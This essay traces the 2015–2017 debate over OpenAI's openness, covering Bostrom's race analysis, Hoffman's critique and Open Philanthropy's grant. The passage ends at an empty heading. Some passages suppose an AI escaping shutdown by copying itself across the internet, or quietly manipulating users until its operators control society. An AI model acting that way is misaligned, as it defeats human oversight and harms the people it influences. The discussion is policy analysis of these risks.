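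A bigger problem with the comparison involves uranium, whose scarcity helps governments limit the spread of real nuclear weapons. The inventors in the story remove that obstacle, but publishing AI code doesn't remove the need for computers. Ruben suggested that early superhuman AI would belong to the few who could afford the hardware and electricity, however many people had the software.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, made this central to his defence of openness. In early 2016 Goertzel, Hibbard and colleagues published an article and petition, *Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, which called on developers to reveal how their AI works and what they use it for. Krakovna replied on 15 March in Hibbard's forum thread *Getting the word out about the petition* (2016). She supported that kind of transparency, but thought open-sourcing advanced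 AI would be dangerous, especially if laypeople got hold of buggy code. The next day Hibbard answered Alexander's essay directly in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

Hibbard thought a hard takeoff unlikely. He expected the first human-level AI to need computing resources that only a few institutions had, and he thought the winner of the race would already be using them fairly efficiently, leaving little room for explosive improvement. The AI would also need knowledge, which it could gain only by interacting with the world, and that takes time. He pointed out that larger mammal brains also have more connections per neuron, so adding neurons gets harder as a brain grows. He also thought governments could detect a secret project by its use of resources and its contact with the world.

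The point about resources is strong, but the one about efficiency is weaker. To win a race, a system only has to be more efficient than its rivals, and it could still be far from the best possible design. Detection also helps little unless governments act before the careless project succeeds.

Alexander mentioned hardware, since his Dr. Amoral runs the stolen plans on a supercomputer, but he didn't consider how few people have one. If computing power is scarce, the risk shifts from the most careless person in the world toward the most careless large laboratory. His argument still holds in this narrower form, especially since he believed that people like Dr. Amoral already ran several of the leading teams.

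In 2026 Alexander conceded much of this point. He wrote in *Open Questions On Open Weights* that he and others had objected to OpenAI's plan before they knew about "compute, training, or scaling", when they assumed AI would consist of algorithms that could leak. Anyone with a copy could then have become a leading laboratory. He finds that scarier than the present situation, where people can use a downloaded model but not improve on it. He now describes himself as neutral on open-weights models. He thinks releasing them freely probably won't be sustainable in the long term, but he would rather wait for that to become clear than put effort and political capital into an immediate ban.

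### Who checks Dr. Good?

Alexander relied on the US government to restrain a company that became too powerful. Hibbard replied that AI is so complex that the companies it enriches could easily capture their regulators. He wanted an informed public to prevent that, and cited Volkswagen, which had been able to lie about its emissions software because the code was a trade secret.

Hibbard also feared a harm that Alexander hadn't considered. Many internet services are free because advertisers and political campaigns pay to influence their users. He expected future AI to influence people much more subtly, in ordinary conversation, until whoever ran it could control society. This could happen in a slow takeoff with well-behaved AI, and the government might not notice any sudden grab for power.

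Hibbard's most awkward question for Alexander was how anyone would know that Dr. Good was good. Alexander defined her as good, but the public would have to judge a real laboratory from outside, which it can't do if everything is secret. Still, people could inspect a laboratory's goals and safety tests without getting the code to run its AI. In her August 2016 article, Krakovna similarly suggested that developers could publish the code that specifies an AI's goals and withhold the code that makes it good at achieving them. She also thought that papers and data were safer to share than complete code, because it is hard to rebuild a working system from them.

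Like Alexander, Hibbard doubted the founders' hope for many roughly equal AIs. He expected a few large ones, because an early leader could use its intelligence to make money and then spend the money on more intelligence. He wanted openness so that the public could watch those few. Alexander relied on governments to break up a monopoly, and Hibbard relied on them to find and stop secret projects. A government too slow or too captured to do one would probably fail at the other.

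### Could anyone keep the secret?

Ben Goertzel (2016), in *Transparent AGI*, doubted that secrecy would work. He thought it made sense only if AGI depended on one simple trick and the public could trust whoever knew it. If AGI took years of work on many different components, the secrets would leak, because employees change jobs and governments have spies. He also thought a large and varied open-source community would build a more reliable system than a company with a narrow commercial aim. Goertzel accepted that openness might make it easier for malicious people to obtain AGI, but he thought secrecy made other failures more likely, particularly by groups with commercial or military goals. He didn't claim that his argument was conclusive.

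Goertzel had a stake in the question. He ran OpenCog, an open-source AGI project, and his page of quick thoughts on the launch, *OpenAI*, had named the new laboratory as a plausible source of resources for it. His point about leaks is reasonable but doesn't settle the matter, because if Dr. Good's secret takes two years to leak, she may have time to finish testing.

Some of Alexander's commenters thought OpenAI could avoid the dilemma by changing its policy later. One of them, Chris, suggested that it publish for now and stop if a hard takeoff began to look likely. This would keep most of the early benefits of openness. But OpenAI would have to recognise the danger in time, which would be difficult if takeoff were sudden, and it could not withdraw what it had already published.

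OpenAI's launch text seems to have left room for such a change. James Babcock, another commenter, reported that the word "safely" disappeared from the promise of broad distribution two days after the announcement. He had read the word as allowing OpenAI to keep its work secret if necessary. He guessed that OpenAI had removed it to avoid putting off recruits who disliked talk of disaster, but he offered no evidence. Sutskever answered Alexander's argument seriously in a private email to the other founders, which became public only years later. Someone had already asked an OpenAI researcher in public what the laboratory would do with an algorithm that might lead to superintelligence. Krakovna quoted the reply to Hibbard as "well, we'd have to talk about it".

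## 2016 to 2017: Nick Bostrom's analysis of openness in AI development

Alexander's case against openness depended on AI improving suddenly and being hard to control. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2016) considered the effects of openness in a much wider range of futures. He knew of no earlier academic work on the question. The Future of Humanity Institute issued the paper as a technical report, and the journal *Global Policy* published a nearly identical version in May 2017. Bostrom tentatively concluded that publishing AI science and code could make the arrival of superintelligence more dangerous, mainly by making the race to build it closer. But he thought that other kinds of openness would help, and that publishing in 2016 might do little harm.

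### Several kinds of openness

A developer can be open about its science, source code, data, safety techniques, capabilities, or goals and plans. Bostrom treated these as separate choices, because a laboratory can explain its goals in detail while keeping its code secret. When he wrote "openness" without specifying a kind, he meant releasing all relevant code as promptly as practicable and publishing freely about algorithms and scientific ideas. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu already did a good deal of this. None of them was as open as possible, since a laboratory could also put webcams and microphones in its offices and let outsiders listen to its meetings.

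Bostrom thought the early effects of openness were mostly good. Code costs almost nothing to copy, so releasing it lets more people use it. The effect on future research is harder to predict and depends partly on whether publishing is compulsory or voluntary. If a law or professional norm made every developer publish, they would all earn less from their discoveries and might invest less in making them. If one laboratory publishes for altruistic reasons, its rivals can learn from its work and still profit from their own secrets. Bostrom's best guess was that this kind of voluntary openness would speed up AI development. He noted a possible exception, based on an economic model by Gilles Saint-Paul in which philanthropic research can displace so much commercial research that growth slows.

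OpenAI resembled the altruistic laboratory in this example, although Bostrom didn't say so. He also gave a selfish reason for openness. Researchers build their reputations by publishing, so a laboratory that lets them publish can hire the best ones more easily.

Bostrom expected faster progress to be good for the world in the short and medium term. Self-driving vehicles, for instance, might eventually prevent most of the 1.2 million annual road deaths. He considered autonomous weapons, surveillance, unemployment and inequality, and found none serious enough to change that judgement.

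### Faster progress

For the long term, Bostrom asked how openness would affect the control problem and what he called the political problem, which was how to ensure that whoever holds powerful AI uses it for the common good. Openness could affect both by speeding up AI, making the race closer, or involving more outsiders.

Faster AI development would leave less time to solve the control problem. Safety researchers already publish most of their work, so extra openness would help them less than it would help other AI researchers, and safety could fall further behind. Bostrom also thought that the safety field was probably growing faster than the rest of AI in 2016, which is a reason to give it time to catch up. But a superintelligence that arrived sooner might prevent a nuclear war or an engineered plague. It might also save many people who would otherwise die before it arrived, since almost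 1% of the population dies each year.

He considered all these effects fairly weak, because a little more openness would change the speed of AI only modestly. LessWrong users had raised a larger worry in December 2015, that a new laboratory with $1 billion in pledges would speed up AI. Bostrom estimated only the effect of more publishing, so he could be right about openness even if OpenAI's existence brought AGI much closer.

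### A closer race

Bostrom put much more weight on competition. Developers normally differ in what they know and how fast they progress. If they all have the same algorithms or even the same code, they differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them will be close to the front. A leader with rivals just behind it loses two options it may need.

The first is the option to pause. Suppose a team finishes an AI and then needs six more months to design, build and test a way of controlling it. If its rivals are less than six months behind, a less careful team can take the lead in that time. Alexander's Dr. Good had much the same problem, but Bostrom explained why starting safety work early might not solve it. A necessary part of the control method may depend on the details of the finished system, so nobody can invent it until the rest of the AI exists. In that case, even a developer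 that had spent years on safety would need time at the end.

The leader may also need to accept a slower or weaker AI for the sake of safety. Bostrom imagined a safe system that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a large lead could use the safe system anyway while researchers looked for a safe method that reduced performance less. Even if they never found one, the leader might have time to arrange a worldwide agreement against the more dangerous systems. A developer with close rivals would have to give up either the safety method or the lead.

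Both arguments depend on some of those rivals being less careful. Bostrom thought a large enough pool of competitors would contain at least one team willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards, and that more competitors would find it harder to agree on restraint. The same reasoning is an objection to founding another laboratory, even one that publishes nothing, but he applied it only to openness.

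### The race model

Bostrom predicted that openness would bring more developers close to the front, citing the race model he had built with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman, in which teams can cut safety to improve their chance of winning. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains the model's maximum capability, µ, as the average difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. When µ is high, a team gains relatively little by cutting safety.

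Each team chooses its safety level only once, and the risk depends on how many teams there are and what they know. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated with Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, when µ is 2 and each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
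| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

With two ignorant teams, skill matters enough that neither gains by cutting corners. With five, each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by taking a risk. But five teams are safer than two when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. With µ at 10, the risk is about 1.3% for two teams and 0.5% for five. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

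Openness would probably raise the number of teams. It would also narrow the differences in their capabilities, which lowers µ in the model. This second effect is an inference from Bostrom's claim that shared code puts developers on a more equal footing. Reducing µ from 2 to 1 raises the risk for two ignorant teams from zero to 50%.

Hostility between teams matters just as much. If each team considered a rival's success only half as bad as a disaster, the 50% risk would fall back to zero. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommended building trust, merging teams, and using research methods in which teams gain little by cutting corners.

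Later models give mixed support to Bostrom's fear. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), competitors always deploy AGI too early. A catastrophe harms everyone equally, whoever causes it, so the harm cancels out when a developer compares moving first with letting a rival do so, and the prospect of a bigger catastrophe doesn't deter anyone. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

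Fudenberg and Koh (2026) are more hopeful in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. They model two firms that can speed up, slow down or stop at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If AI gets ahead of safety, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. When the danger is low, both firms race. At intermediate levels, either racing or restraint can be an equilibrium, and when the danger is high enough, racing at full speed no longer is. Both firms earn money throughout, so both have profits to lose, whereas in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* almost the whole prize goes to the winner.

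Their model also reverses a finding from the 2013 model, in which teams are safest when they know nothing about one another. Bostrom cited that finding as a reason for caution about revealing capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Real laboratories can respond to their rivals, unlike the teams in the 2013 model, which choose only once. This favours the newer result, at least for a race between two firms. Neither result is a reason to publish code, since a developer can reveal how capable its AI is without explaining how to build it.

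### Monopoly and the singleton

Bostrom agreed with OpenAI's founders that openness would make a monopoly less likely. He quoted Musk's view that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group would have it to itself. He counted this as an attraction, although its importance would depend on whose wishes would prevail if a small group did take control.

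He then distinguished monopoly from a singleton, which he thought the world might need. A singleton is a world order with one top-level decision-making agency, able to solve global coordination problems. It could be run by a small group for its own benefit or by a government in which many people had a say. Someone could therefore consistently oppose rule by a single company and still want a singleton. Openness would make both monopoly and a singleton less likely.

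His main reason for wanting one was that attack may at some point become much easier than defence. If many independent groups could cheaply engineer a microbe that devastates the natural environment, and nobody could afford adequate protection, one of them would probably release it eventually, perhaps by accident or during blackmail. The same might be true of cyberweapons, drones, or weapons that only a superintelligence could invent. Avoiding this would require robust global coordination, which is probably easier when fewer groups hold advanced AI.

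A second danger was to the welfare of digital minds. Competing owners would keep copying digital workers until another copy, even driven as hard as possible, earned no more than it cost to run. If one country passed laws to protect the workers, the owners could move the software elsewhere.

These are good reasons to want coordination, but they don't show that a singleton would probably be decent. Someone who expected any singleton to be a tyranny could accept everything Bostrom wrote about microbes and still prefer openness. Bostrom judged that, for someone trying to minimise existential risk, the political effects of a closer race seemed bad on balance.

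### Would many AIs restrain one another?

The founders had also hoped that many AIs would keep any single one in check. Bostrom called this reasoning "quite problematic". Having many competing humans did little to protect the other hominid species that once shared the planet with them, and having many competing AIs might do as little to protect us. If laboratories use the same published code, their AIs may also share a flaw and all fail in the same way, in which case having many would be no safer than having one.

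Different AIs can also interact badly. Bostrom cited the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in American share prices, as evidence that even simple algorithms can interact to cause unexpected failures. And if a balance between AIs did help, a single developer might be better at creating it, since that developer could make several systems of equal strength. Those systems would probably resemble one another, but so would systems that many developers built from the same code.

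Bostrom did try to make the best case for the founders. He assumed for the sake of argument that AIs stay safe as long as they have different goals, even if they share a design. Separate developers would give them different goals, whereas a single developer would have little reason to build an AI that worked for someone else. The AIs might then compete for human customers as companies do. But a state enforces the law on companies. Without one, Bostrom thought, people might be more like the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, which hoped to survive by siding with whichever strong power would win.

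### How shared ideas help small groups

Openness could also change who wins the race, because computing power matters more if everyone has the best algorithms. Rich people and governments can buy computing power, and it is already spread fairly widely around the world. Bostrom thought a single company was more likely to make a crucial algorithmic discovery in secret than to acquire most of the world's computers. Openness might therefore leave power distributed roughly as it was before AI.

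But this assumes that computing power is what developers lack. If the missing ingredient is an idea, openness could have the opposite effect, and Bostrom illustrated this in a footnote with a model that he called too simple to be realistic. Building an AI takes *k* key ideas. Each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of *r* per year, independently of the others. The chance that someone working alone finds a given idea within *y* years is

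*p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*).

A group of *n* researchers searches *n* times as fast, so its chance is

*q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*).

The lone researcher finds all *k* necessary ideas with probability *p*^*k*, and the group does so with probability *q*^*k*. The group is therefore (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely to succeed.

Suppose that *r* is 0.01, so that a researcher has roughly a 1% chance a year of finding each idea, and that ten people work together for ten years. Then *p* is about 9.5% and *q* about 63%. If the AI needs only one idea, the group is about 6.6 times as likely to succeed as someone working alone. If it needs three, the group is about 293 times as likely to succeed, with about a one in four chance compared with less than one in a thousand for the lone researcher.

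Suppose that everyone publishes the first two ideas and only the last is missing. The group's chance rises from 25% to 63%, but the lone researcher's rises about 110-fold, to 9.5%. If ten people worked separately, the chance that at least one of them would succeed would also be 63%. When researchers must find everything in secret, a big organisation gains a large advantage by pooling its ideas. Publishing removes most of that advantage, because anyone can start from the published ideas and add the last one.

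This matters most if there is a "hardware overhang", where the world already has enough computing power for a superintelligence and lacks only the algorithm. In that case, Bostrom thought openness would make it more likely that a small group would control the future, which is roughly what OpenAI's founders wanted to prevent. If computing power is the obstacle instead, a small group with the last missing idea can't do much with it. Bostrom did not know in 2016 which case was more likely, so he drew no conclusion about how openness would affect existing powers.

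### Help from outsiders

If a laboratory publishes its AI, outsiders can help make it both safer and more powerful. Bostrom suggested that they might help more with safety. Developers soon find out if their AI is less capable than they thought, because it fails at its tasks. They get much less feedback about whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about its safety, and a sceptical outsider is more useful there.

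Bostrom also wrote that outsiders might care more about safety than the laboratory's own staff, who have stronger selfish reasons to work on capabilities. For an unusually altruistic laboratory the reverse could be true, and openness would bring in people with less concern for the public good. He added in a note that most groups will consider themselves exceptionally altruistic whether or not they are. That warning applies to any laboratory that wants to keep its work secret on safety grounds, including the kind that DeepMind's founders or OpenAI's critics might have preferred.

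Knowing what AI can do would also help the public prepare and help a government see when to take over a leading project. Outsiders would need information about capabilities and plans for this, but not the code. Publishing the code could make a takeover harder by spreading the technology among many countries.

Bostrom therefore favoured partial openness. He thought sharing safety techniques was clearly good, as long as it didn't reveal too much else, and he generally welcomed openness about goals and governance. This position avoids much of the choice between secrecy and publication that Alexander and Hibbard had argued about. It helps less when a safety method depends on the details of the system, because outsiders can't do much for a system they haven't been shown. Bostrom thought a pause would matter most in that case.

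### A promise that OpenAI could withdraw

Bostrom thought most of the danger came from openness in the last stage of the race to superintelligence. If superintelligence was still far off in 2016, anything OpenAI published then would have spread to everyone long before it mattered. He therefore thought a project might publish early, collect the benefits, and stop publishing at the right time. One of Alexander's commenters had suggested the same policy.

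A laboratory's ability to reverse a policy of openness weakens one of the main reasons for adopting it. People who fear a monopoly want assurance that they will get a share of advanced AI. If a laboratory can stop publishing whenever it likes, they can infer little from its openness today about what it will do when the technology becomes valuable. Bostrom wrote that a reversible policy "cannot serve as a credible commitment to share the fruits of advanced AI".

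A binding promise of openness would give developers less reason to hurry and make cooperation easier, because they would expect to benefit from AI even if a rival built it first. In the race model, this means lower enmity between them. But the promise would also force a laboratory to publish at the most dangerous time.

OpenAI made only a loose commitment to publish when it launched. Its early openness was a weak guarantee because OpenAI remained free to withhold its work, as it began to do with some of it in 2019.

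Bostrom described ways to share the benefits without sharing the code. Developers could own stock in one another, run joint research ventures or pledge to collaborate, perhaps with a trusted neutral party to monitor their progress.

### Present people or future people

Whether openness is good also depends on whose interests count. Someone who gives future generations as much weight as people now alive will care most about existential risk, because extinction would prevent all those future lives. That person will see losing the option to pause as a serious drawback of openness. Someone who mainly cares about people alive today will find speed more attractive, since an earlier superintelligence might save them from ageing and disease.

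A closer race also looks better from the second point of view. Bostrom assumed that a future civilisation would have enormous resources and that, beyond some point, extra wealth does a person little good. A tiny share would then be almost as good as a large one and far better than nothing, so an ordinary person might reasonably accept some extra risk for a better chance that nobody would be left out.

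Bostrom returned to the interests of present people a decade later in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He assumed that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it. On those figures, launching it immediately would increase their life expectancy unless the chance of it killing everyone were above 97%. For many of the assumptions he tried, though, the best course was to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years, because safety research should advance fastest once researchers have the real system to study.

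A close race could take away the pause after AGI arrives. Bostrom's 2026 results therefore make openness about code look less attractive even for people who care only about the present generation, though he doesn't draw that conclusion himself. In 2016 he had worried that competition would leave company leaders and policymakers no choice about pausing. In the later paper he expects competition to govern how soon AGI arrives, but thinks that in some scenarios they could choose to pause afterwards.

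The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, found the focus on people alive today very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work had emphasised the vast number of people who might live in the future. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom presented this focus as a limit on the paper's scope. He said he had planned to analyse existential risk too, but had set it aside for future work that "might never get done". The later paper does not withdraw his 2016 argument about future generations.

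### No verdict on OpenAI

Bostrom mentioned OpenAI only twice, once to say that it had made openness part of its brand and once to quote Musk on its purpose. He never said whether its founders had been right to create it. That judgment would have required estimates of how much OpenAI would actually publish and what would have happened without it, and he didn't attempt either. He may also have preferred not to take sides, since Musk's donation had helped pay for his new research centre and all three founders of DeepMind had given him comments on the paper, for which he thanked them.

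The paper is therefore weaker evidence against the founding than it might seem. It gives strong reasons to worry about publishing code late in a close race, but it supports some of what OpenAI promised and allows that early publication might be harmless. Its case against openness also doesn't hold in every setting. *ai 2040 transparency plan*, a later proposal on LessWrong, recommends making almost all algorithmic secrets and experiments public immediately as part of an agreement between the United States and China. If such an agreement could stop developers from racing, publishing would do less of the damage Bostrom feared and would help each side check on the other.

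The AI-risk community was still divided when Krakovna reviewed the debate in August 2016. She found that some people feared concentrated power, while many worried about what might happen if anyone could obtain an AGI's code. She thought complete secrecy and complete openness both "seem really bad", and she used Bostrom's paper to look for something in between. She distinguished strategic information, such as goals, forecasts and the membership of ethics boards, from technical information, such as papers, data and code. She reported Bostrom's view that openness about strategy was probably good in both the short and the long term, while openness about technical work was good at first but could become harmful later by worsening the AI race.

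Her own worry, which applied even without a race, was that a developer might release everything needed to run an AGI before testing it properly. Anyone with enough computing power could then start it, and it might copy itself across the internet before anyone could shut it down. But she thought it impractical to keep all code secret, because researchers want recognition and need to reproduce one another's results. She proposed that the leading companies agree on guidelines for what to share in the short and long term. She conceded that it would be hard to verify what a company was actually sharing, or to enforce either openness or secrecy, but saw little harm in writing the expectations down.

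## 2017: from objecting to openness to objecting to OpenAI's existence

In April 2017 the blogger Ben Hoffman went beyond Krakovna and Bostrom's question of how much of its work an AI laboratory should publish, and asked whether OpenAI should be doing the work at all. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, he described the laboratory as a case of good people spending money on a serious problem and making it worse.

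Parts of Hoffman's complaint were old. LessWrong users had worried in December 2015 that OpenAI would speed up AI, and in 2016 Rob Bensinger of MIRI had mentioned the danger of an arms race without blaming anyone. Hoffman treated that danger as a reason to oppose OpenAI. He also made a new charge, that OpenAI was taking money, attention and talent away from people working on the control problem. He was responding to a $30 million grant to OpenAI from Open Philanthropy, which already funded several AI-risk groups.

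### Harm in either case

Hoffman didn't know whether the research at OpenAI and DeepMind would lead to superintelligence, so he argued each case separately.

If it would, Hoffman thought OpenAI made a race more likely. DeepMind had been far enough ahead to stop and check its work, and now it had a credible rival. Bostrom had already explained that close rivals take away the option to pause. Hoffman described how mistrust could make this worse. A team that fears its rival is about to release something dangerous may skip safety steps to get there first. The rival sees that team rushing, trusts itself more than it trusts them, and hurries out its own AI, which is probably but not certainly safe. By publishing its results, OpenAI also helped other competitors, some of whom might care less about safety than either laboratory.

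Hoffman thought the research would probably not lead to superintelligence. In that case, he thought, OpenAI would do harm by presenting ordinary AI research as a route to safe superintelligence. MIRI and Bostrom's institute would find it harder to raise money, and newcomers who wanted to work on the control problem would have trouble finding the groups that specialised in it.

### What the two cases leave out

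Hoffman's argument covers both possible cases, since research either leads to superintelligence or it doesn't. But the argument works only if OpenAI does more harm than good in both cases, and he said much more about the harm than the good.

In his argument about a race, he mostly assumed a hard takeoff. He acknowledged that developers might have plenty of time to correct their mistakes if OpenAI's research led to superintelligence gradually, but he didn't explain why OpenAI would still make humanity less safe in that case. He also gave little weight to OpenAI's safety research, which would be most useful if superintelligence came from the methods it studied.

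If the research was a dead end, the harm depends on whether OpenAI took resources from MIRI and similar groups or attracted new resources. Hoffman gave reasons to suspect that it took them from existing groups, but no figures for donations or recruits. He also thought sharing weak AI with the world would be very good, but for human welfare rather than safety.

An intermediate possibility, which is worse for OpenAI, is that its research never produces a superintelligence but still hastens one by bringing more money and people into the field. OpenAI could then speed up AI and divert safety resources at the same time. But Hoffman remarked in the comments that OpenAI's researchers would presumably be doing AI research somewhere else if it didn't exist.

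### Would anyone defend the original plan?

Hoffman had discussed OpenAI with many people in the AI-risk community. They often tried to make the best case for it, he wrote, but none would say they personally agreed with founding OpenAI "as conceived".

This is weak evidence about the community as a whole. Hoffman didn't say how many people he had asked or how he had chosen them, and a few LessWrong users had defended the founders' decision in 2015. But it fits the private pessimism that Soares later recalled.

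The objection was to OpenAI "as conceived", and commenters disagreed about whether it had since changed. One replied that it already had, and that everyone close to it agreed the "Open" survived in name only. Another pointed out that Sutskever and Brockman had said they wouldn't release dangerous work. But someone recalled that Musk had recently told a conference panel that AI needed to be democratised.

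Hoffman called the mixture of messages "strategic ambiguity". He thought people should judge OpenAI by its public promises, and that something was badly wrong if a laboratory could promise to do what experts considered harmful and draw so few public complaints. If OpenAI had a better plan than AI for everybody, he suggested, it could start by persuading Musk. That was a reasonable demand of a laboratory with Musk as co-chair, but we can infer little from it about what the staff would publish.

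### One more laboratory

Paul Christiano, Hoffman's former housemate and by then a safety researcher at OpenAI, replied to him under *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* on 4 April. He agreed that *N* + 1 groups are generally harder to coordinate than *N*, but thought Hoffman had overstated the effect. In his view, a sufficiently well-intentioned newcomer was nearly as likely to improve coordination as to harm it. He therefore suspected that they really disagreed about whether OpenAI was more committed than its rivals to making AI go well. He asked whether Hoffman, in Musk's position and expecting Google to do something destructive, would have left Google to it and hoped for the best.

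Other commenters objected that Hoffman had the number of competitors wrong. Facebook, Google Brain, Microsoft and Baidu all had large AI research groups before OpenAI existed. Andrew Schreiber thought AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, had done far more than OpenAI to start a race, because its victories over the best human players had alarmed governments in Asia. Hoffman conceded he might have overestimated DeepMind.

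In the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the risk of disaster depends heavily on the number of teams. With the settings that gave two ignorant teams a 50% risk, a single team has no reason to cut corners and the risk is zero. If DeepMind had been alone at the front, OpenAI's arrival would have raised the risk from zero to 50%. If there had already been five teams, a sixth would have raised it only from 80% to about 83%. The model is too simple for anyone to take these figures literally, but they show why the two sides disagreed so strongly about a single laboratory.

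Christiano also thought that OpenAI's openness in 2017 hardly affected the control problem. He expected future competitors to need computers and researchers much more than old results, and he thought a monopoly on AI had "always been extremely remote". If a monopoly was that unlikely, openness looks less dangerous, but the case for OpenAI also looks weaker, because its founders had justified the laboratory largely by the danger of a monopoly. He accepted that an unconditional promise to publish everything could become a problem, and wished OpenAI had explained itself differently.

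He also admitted that OpenAI wasn't yet investing much in alignment. Sarah Constantin, another commenter, worried about the kind of safety work it did. Christiano studied how to control AI built with existing machine-learning methods, while MIRI wanted a theory that would hold for an AI able to rewrite itself. Constantin thought Christiano's problem was easier, and that OpenAI's prominence would lead technical people to mistake it for the whole problem. Christiano replied that MIRI considered his approach impossible, not easy. He gave it roughly even odds of working and thought researchers should try such approaches thoroughly before uniting behind something much harder.

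In June a commenter added that OpenAI and DeepMind had just published joint research on training AI from human preferences. The two rivals could evidently cooperate on safety, at least when doing so put neither at a competitive disadvantage.

### Cranks, commons and early warnings

In the discussion on LessWrong, one user described an acquaintance at a top machine-learning group who was less worried about superintelligence than about being murdered by "rationalists", as LessWrong's users often call themselves. The user said most machine-learning researchers regarded people who feared superintelligence as "uneducated cranks addled by sci fi".

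Someone who had worked at a machine-learning startup disagreed. The staff had debated superintelligence over lunch and expected it to become a serious problem eventually. But their models needed constant adjustment and struggled with fairly simple language tasks, and nobody could see how solving those tasks would suddenly produce a superintelligence. The staff expected to be more careful as superintelligence got closer. This objection weakened Hoffman's argument less than it might seem, because he also thought current work was probably not on the path to superintelligence.

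The contempt for AI-risk groups gave OpenAI's defenders a better argument. On Hoffman's blog, Jeffrey Ladish wrote that MIRI could never impress AI researchers as much as real advances in their own field would, and that a laboratory that produced such advances might get them to take safety seriously. Hoffman answered that some of those researchers would have to do safety research, not just repeat the words. He added that OpenAI had diluted the idea of safety by implying that widespread access was a safety measure.

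LessWrong user Vaniver brought up the unilateralist's curse. When many people could each take the same action alone, the person most optimistic about it is the one who acts, even if most of the others correctly think it harmful. Suppose ten groups are each considering a harmful project, and their estimates of its value vary around the true value in a bell curve whose standard deviation equals the size of the harm. Each group has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the project beneficial, but the chance that at least one will is about 82%.

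The remark came up in the LessWrong thread on *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, during an exchange about violence against AI researchers, which Hoffman had begged readers not to consider. It also fits the founding of OpenAI fairly well, since Musk and Altman didn't need anyone's permission. But few people could raise pledges of $1 billion, so the unilateralist's curse applied to few potential founders, and Altman had at least talked to MIRI beforehand.

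### $30 million and a board seat

Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was $10 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy (2017) announced that, as part of the arrangement, its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work with one other director. OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy had responded by proposing this broader partnership. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to encourage work on alignment and future policy problems.

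Open Philanthropy expected the money to do some good but said the case for the grant depended on the partnership. It reasoned that AI risk would matter most if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, and that in that case OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group that worked only on reducing risk. It could find only two organisations, OpenAI and DeepMind, that were openly trying to build such AI, did leading research and employed top researchers. DeepMind belonged to Google and had no use for a charity's donation.

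The funder, Open Philanthropy, listed Alexander's essay among its sources and said it had disagreed with how OpenAI, at its launch, described the risks and the best ways to reduce them. It thought distributing AI broadly might make the world safer or more dangerous. But OpenAI had since published material closer to Open Philanthropy's view, and the funder no longer knew of any clear disagreement. It could therefore reject part of the 2015 plan and still support the laboratory, a position incompatible with Hoffman's argument about a rival to DeepMind.

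Open Philanthropy also disclosed that Christiano and his OpenAI colleague Dario Amodei were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy relied largely on its technical advisers when it judged OpenAI and DeepMind to be the leading candidates, and it didn't say how much it had relied on the two who worked at OpenAI.

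Constantin wrote in the comments on *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, "From the outside, this looks like nepotism." She didn't think friendships alone made a grant unfair. In her view, a friend might reasonably get someone a job interview, but the employer should still use some impersonal test before hiring them. She also argued that when a funder supports an organisation in order to influence it, most of the good this does happens in private, where the public can't check the results, and that disclosure couldn't solve this problem.

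In Wiblin and Harris's *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring* (2018), Karnofsky contrasted GiveWell, which looks for proven charities and can set out its whole case online, with his organisation Open Philanthropy, which often makes risky grants that take expertise and trust to understand. This approach is coherent, but it requires a lot of trust when the grant goes to the donor's housemates.

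### The comparison with MIRI

The year before, Open Philanthropy had given MIRI $500,000. The OpenAI grant was 60 times as large, or 20 times as large per year.

| | OpenAI, 2017 | MIRI, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | $30 million over three years | $500,000, with a strong chance of renewal the next year |
| Scale | 3% of the $1 billion pledged at the launch | About a quarter of a year's budget |
| Investigation | Office visits and talks with OpenAI's leaders, other organisations and advisers | Detailed reviews of recent research by advisers and eight outside academics |
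| Main reason to give | Influence over safety and governance | The reviewers might have underrated MIRI, which had also done valuable early work on the control problem |
| Main reservation | Different starting assumptions about AI risk | Limited progress on research that seemed unlikely to help much |

The funder had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years but decided against it because of reservations about MIRI's mathematical research. It compared the work it had reviewed to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made real progress, the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for.

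The two decisions were more consistent than they looked to Hoffman, who couldn't see how both made sense in the same organisation. Open Philanthropy's advisers thought MIRI's work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years, the scenario in which the funder expected OpenAI to matter most. Their intuition was that safety research should be "closely coupled with cutting-edge capabilities research". Anyone who shares that intuition will find the difference between the grants much less puzzling, though not necessarily that one was 60 times the other.

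### What did the seat cost?

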